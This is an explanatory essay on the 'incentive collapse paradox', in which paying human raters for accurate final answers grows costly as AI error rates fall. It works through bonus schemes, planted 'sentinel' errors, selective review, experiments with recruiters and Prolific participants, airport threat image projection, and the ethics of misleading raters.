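Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li describe a general version of the paradox in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI gives the rater an answer that is wrong with probability *p*. The rater chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which costs *c*(*e*), and corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*). A rater who overlooks an error submits the AI's answer unchanged.

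Suppose the payer offers *R* for each final answer that is right. On average, the rater gains

*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*)) − *c*(*e*)

Effort affects only the term *p* × *q*(*e*), because the AI gets the other answers right by itself. The rater adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

If *p* falls to a tenth of its old value, *R* must grow tenfold to keep effort the same. Because nearly all the final answers are right, the payer owes *R* almost every time, so average pay also grows as 1/*p*.

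In the paper's simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = ½*e*², so *R* has to be *e* ÷ *p*. If the unit is a dollar, full effort costs the rater 50 cents, or one minute of time at $30 an hour. The table shows what it takes to get a rater to catch 80% of the AI's errors, an effort that costs the rater 32 cents per answer.

| AI's error rate | Payment per right answer | Average pay, careful rater | Average pay, rater who approves everything unread |
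|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $7.20 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $79.20 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | $799.20 |

In every row, the careful rater earns 64 cents more than the inattentive one. Only those 64 cents reward effort, and the rest pays raters for the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar free-riding effect in finance. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent (pay beyond what compensates for the effort).

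These results assume that pay never falls below zero. A payer who could fine raters for wrong answers would spend much less on average, but the fine would also grow in proportion to 1/*p* and reach $800 at an error rate of 0.1%.

### When a worse AI is cheaper

According to Wharton, a rational firm may respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional failures without human review, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

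The last option is counterintuitive, but it follows from the formula. Suppose each uncorrected error costs the payer $5,000 and full effort catches every error. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the payer can buy full effort for $10 per answer. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, full effort costs $100 per answer, so the payer does better to skip the review and lose an average of $50 per answer, which is $40 more than with the less accurate AI.

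Using a worse model to keep raters attentive only makes sense if the payer has no better way to motivate them. A payer considering this should probably change the pay scheme first.

### More complicated accuracy rules

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that average pay still grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero, for any rule that depends only on which final answers are right. Such rules include a bonus for 99% accuracy and pay based on a random sample of answers. For a risk-neutral rater, the minimum average pay grows at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), which grows much more slowly than 1/*p*. When *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/*p*) triples, while 1/*p* becomes 100 times larger.

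The proof applies to a single rule that has to work at every error rate. A payer who knows *p* could instead write a new rule for each AI and judge very large batches. In a batch of 5,000 answers from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a rater who approves everything leaves about 50 errors, and one who catches 80% leaves about ten. In a separate calculation using the same model, a lump sum of about $2,300 for leaving no more than 15 errors would make 80% effort the rater's best choice, at an average cost of only 44 cents per answer.

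This is an exception, but not a very useful one, because the payer would have to find out how many of the 5,000 final answers were right, which is the job it hired the rater to do. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch would need 50,000 answers. If the batch size stays fixed, pay per answer again grows without limit as the AI improves.

### A bonus for catching real AI errors

The payer could pay a bonus only when a rater corrects a real AI error, so that raters aren't rewarded for the AI's own accuracy. The proof doesn't cover this rule, because the payer has to know that the AI's original answer was wrong, not just how accurate the final answers are. The following calculations apply the paper's model to this bonus but are not results from the paper.

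If the bonus is *B*, the rater's average gain is *p* × *e* × *B* − ½*e*², and the best effort level is *p* × *B*. For 80% effort, *B* has to be 0.8 ÷ *p*, the same sum as before. But now the payer owes it only when the rater catches an error, so average pay is

*p* × 0.8 × (0.8 ÷ *p*) = $0.64

whatever the AI's error rate. The paradox seems to vanish, but only for a rater who doesn't mind risk.

For comparison, suppose a rater values a payment at its square root, so $64 feels only eight times as good as $1. The best effort level is then *p* × √*B*, and *B* has to be (0.8 ÷ *p*)².

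| AI's error rate | Bonus, risk-neutral rater | Average pay | Bonus, risk-averse rater | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $0.64 | $64 | $5.12 |
| 1% | $80 | $0.64 | $6,400 | $51.20 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $0.64 | $640,000 | $512 |

For this rater, average pay again grows as 1/*p*. The square root exaggerates the problem because it treats each answer as a separate gamble and ignores other income. Real raters would fall between the two cases.

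A small budget also limits effort. If the largest bonus a payer can offer is $50, even a risk-neutral rater's effort falls to 50% at an error rate of 1% and to 5% at 0.1%. A payer who can afford the $800 bonus still can't predict the total cost. For a batch of 1,000 answers with an error rate of 0.1%, the payer owes $640 on average, but has a 45% chance of owing nothing and a 19% chance of owing at least $1,600.

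Someone also has to judge whether each reported error is real. Suppose raters dispute 1% of the AI's right answers and each dispute costs $5 to settle. At an error rate of 10%, the payer spends about $5.60 on judging for each real error caught. At 0.1%, false disputes outnumber real catches by about 12 to one, and the cost rises to about $67. If the bonus at that error rate is $800 and the judge wrongly accepts one false dispute in 20, the payer also loses about $400 per 1,000 answers in undeserved bonuses. With a bonus that large, raters would probably dispute more than 1% of right answers.

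### Planted AI errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* solves the problem by deliberately adding AI errors. For each item, with probability ρ, the payer shows the rater an AI answer the payer knows is wrong, which the paper calls a sentinel task. A rater who corrects the error earns a bonus *b*. Raters know ρ and *b*, but they must choose how much effort to spend on an item before they can tell whether it is a sentinel task.

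The average gain is now ρ × *b* × *q*(*e*) − *c*(*e*), and the rater's best effort satisfies

ρ × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

In the simple case, effort equals ρ × *b*, so it doesn't depend on the AI's real error rate. With 10% of items planted and a bonus of $8, a risk-neutral rater chooses 80% effort and earns an average of 64 cents, whether the AI is wrong once in ten answers or once in a thousand. The risk-averse rater from the last table would need a bonus of $64, again at any error rate.

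Planting errors gives raters an incentive to look for flaws, but rare errors are still expensive to find. If the AI makes errors in 0.1% of items and a rater catches 80% of them, the rater finds one real error in every 1,250 ordinary items. Each real error caught then costs about $890, including bonuses and the cost of the planted items. Paying for right answers instead would cost about $1 million per real error caught. Even with planting, a payer who loses only $100 from an error should let the AI work unchecked.

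The payer can use many planted errors with small bonuses or a few with large ones. More planting makes raters more careful, but each planted item takes the place of one whose label could have given the payer new information. The paper derives the best planting rate for a given bonus when the payer wants to estimate an average from raters' labels. With a bonus of $8, a base payment of $1 per item and negligible costs for making the errors, the best rate is about 11%. With a bonus of $80, it falls to about 1.2%.

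The rule as described works only if spotting an error is the hard part, because the model covers only raters who either find an error or leave the AI's answer alone. If raters accept or reject critiques instead, the payer also needs the earlier penalty for rejecting correct ones, or raters will reject everything. The payer can apply that penalty to critiques it knows are correct. If planted false critiques and known correct ones each make up 10% of the total, and checking a critique costs the rater $2, the bonus and the penalty must each exceed $20.

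A rater who corrects a real error earns nothing under the basic rule, which would seem unfair to anyone who noticed. At an error rate of 0.1%, also paying the $8 for real catches would add less than a cent per item, plus the cost of judging those catches.

### Errors that look real

A payer can change a good AI answer, for example by switching a label, moving the box drawn around an object in a picture or altering a sentence. This produces as many errors as the payer wants, but they may not resemble the AI's own. The payer can instead reuse real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past. These look natural but are scarce when the AI is good. At an error rate of 0.1%, raters who catch 80% of errors would have to review 125,000 answers to collect 100 mistakes, and those may look dated once the developer releases a new model.

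A payer who doesn't control the AI can pick items that the AI is known to get wrong. The researchers like this option less because it changes the mix of items. For numerical answers, the size of the error also matters, since a careful rater may reasonably let a tiny error pass, while anyone can spot a huge one without reading.

If raters learn to recognise planted errors, they can save their effort for those. Their effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. With a bonus of $8, a rater who puts the chance at 10% chooses 80% effort, one who puts it at 5% chooses 40%, and one who can always tell makes no effort on ordinary items. Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in to identify gold questions, which suggests that raters who pool their experience could tell planted items from ordinary ones some of the time.

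A planted error can sometimes be a little unnatural and still work. In proofreading, most of the effort goes into reading the text, and correcting a mistake takes seconds. The researchers point out that a planted error therefore only has to require the same careful reading as a real one. If raters can spot it from the first line or from a change in writing style, they learn to skip that reading.

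### Removing the planted errors

The payer must remove planted errors before using the data. If 1,000 of 10,000 answers are planted errors, a rater who catches 80% of errors approves about 200 of them. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the rater also approves about two of its real errors, so leaving the planted errors in would do far more damage than the AI's own mistakes.

A payer who only wants a clean set of answers can delete the planted items, but estimating an average takes more care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* starts from the AI's predictions for all items and adjusts them using the corrections raters made on ordinary ones. It weights each correction by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of items that are planted, because planted items contribute nothing to the estimate. It also weights each correction by 1 ÷ *q*(*e*), where *q*(*e*) is the catch rate, to allow for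 errors that raters missed. With 10% planted and an 80% catch rate, each correction counts about 1.39 times, before any weighting for how the payer selected the items.

To calculate the second weight, the payer needs to know what fraction of real errors raters catch. The payer can estimate this from the fraction of planted errors they catch, but if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too high and the payer will correct the results too little.

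The researchers report that their method reached the same precision as other methods for about 80% less money on a survey of American voters and about 70% less on data about proteins. Both tests used raters simulated with the effort formula above, not human raters, so the savings show what would happen if people behaved as the model predicts. In a further test, the simulated raters put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. This suggests that the method can tolerate lazier raters, but it does not show how it would handle raters who recognise the planted items or reject everything.

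### How people respond to a good AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how an AI's quality affects the people who use it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's description of the experiment. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability, which wasn't obvious from the applications. By Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with a low-quality AI or no AI.

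*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites Dell'Acqua's finding that more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, and reports a milder version of the problem in its own experiment. Participants on Prolific judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement and a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy. This is the kind of accuracy pay that should fail to keep raters attentive when the AI is reliable.

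In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. The theory predicts a much larger drop. If the AI is 95% sure, even a perfect check adds only 1.75 cents to a person's average pay, not counting the lottery, so someone who values their time at $12 an hour should spend about five seconds checking the statement. People spent an average of 47 seconds per statement across all statements.

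Conscientiousness and overconfidence may each explain some of the extra work. Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true. On statements where the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. The extra work was therefore worth little to the payer, at least on those statements.

A second round compared people who saw the AI's estimates with people who were told only what share of all statements was true. Seeing the estimates reduced the use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements and the average time from 48 to 45 seconds. The researchers estimate that this made people's own judgement only slightly less precise, mostly on statements the AI rated false with high confidence.

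Neither experiment varied the pay, so they can't show whether planted errors or a larger bonus would have restored the lost effort. They do suggest that the formulas underestimate raters' willingness to check without a financial reward, since people checked less when it no longer paid but didn't stop.

### Checking only where the AI is likely to fail

A payer may get more accurate judgments by asking for fewer checks. In the second round, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide whenever it estimated a statement's chance of being true at below 33% or above 69%, and sent people only the uncertain statements. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help and about 73.3% for the AI alone. Hiding the AI's estimates from people on the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

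That AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so its uncertain cases contained plenty of errors for people to find. A payer worried about a much better model's rare, confident mistakes can't use the same rule, because nobody would review them.

The payer may still know where mistakes are likely to be. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that knowing which tasks AI handles well is one of the most valuable skills for people who work with it. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of items. The error rate among those items is 20%, so $4 per right answer is enough to get 80% effort. Reviewing those five items in every 100 costs about $19. If the errors were spread evenly, the same catch rate would cost about $8,000 under accuracy pay.

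The estimate for the other 95% can become outdated whenever the developer changes the model, so the payer still needs some random checks. Planted errors can keep raters attentive during those checks.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted targets for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial and removes it so that the screener can assess the real bag. If the screener clears the bag, the software displays a message that they missed a projected threat.

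Screeners usually earn ordinary wages, and airports use the results mainly for training and assessment rather than to pay a bonus per catch. The practice shows that people can work for years knowing that most of the threats they find will be fake. The fake threats also make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Screeners meet so few real bombs that it is almost impossible to measure how much the practice improves their detection.

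Luck strongly affects individual scores, as in the earlier test with 20 planted flaws. A screener who catches 70% of threats on average and sees 30 projected threats in a month could score from about 54% to 86% that month.

The X-ray machine also shows the screener a projected gun without any judgment about it, whereas a planted AI error comes with advice that the answer is right. The closest equivalent in X-ray screening would be detection software set to leave a gun unmarked. Success in finding projected guns is therefore only indirect evidence that people will overrule an AI.

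### Showing raters false advice

Planting AI errors deliberately misleads raters, and some will lose money by believing what the payer showed them. The practice is much easier to justify if the payer tells raters about it in advance. The payer doesn't need to keep it secret, since the effort formula assumes that raters know how often the payer plants errors and how much they can earn by correcting them. The payer only has to hide which items have planted errors until the rater has answered.

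The payer should then tell raters the right answers to the planted items. A doctor who approves a planted wrong drug dose might remember it later, and raters who miss an error are the most likely to have believed it. Immediate feedback, as at airports, prevents this but lets raters compare notes on which items were planted. For most work, telling them at the end of the batch is probably soon enough. For medical or legal claims that a rater might act on, the payer should tell them at once, even if this lets raters identify planted items.

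Planting errors can also make the AI seem less accurate than it is. If 10% of items contain planted errors and the AI itself is wrong 0.1% of the time, raters will see errors about a hundred times as often as the AI makes them. They may start to overrule correct answers, or distrust the same model when they use it elsewhere. Telling them the real error rate, if the payer knows it, would help.

The strongest objection to planting errors is that they could cause harm in live decisions. A false reading planted in a real patient's scan could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas a false answer planted in training data harms nobody if the payer removes it. Airports solve this by removing the fake threat before the screener decides about the bag. A hospital without an equally reliable safeguard should use old cases whose outcomes are already known.

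*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* recommends that anyone who adopts the scheme ensure fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Fair wages are the easiest to neglect, because a rater paid mostly for finding planted errors could earn very little from a batch that happens to contain few. The payer can set the number of planted errors in each batch instead of leaving it to chance, and pay a base wage that makes the work worthwhile even for someone who misses several.
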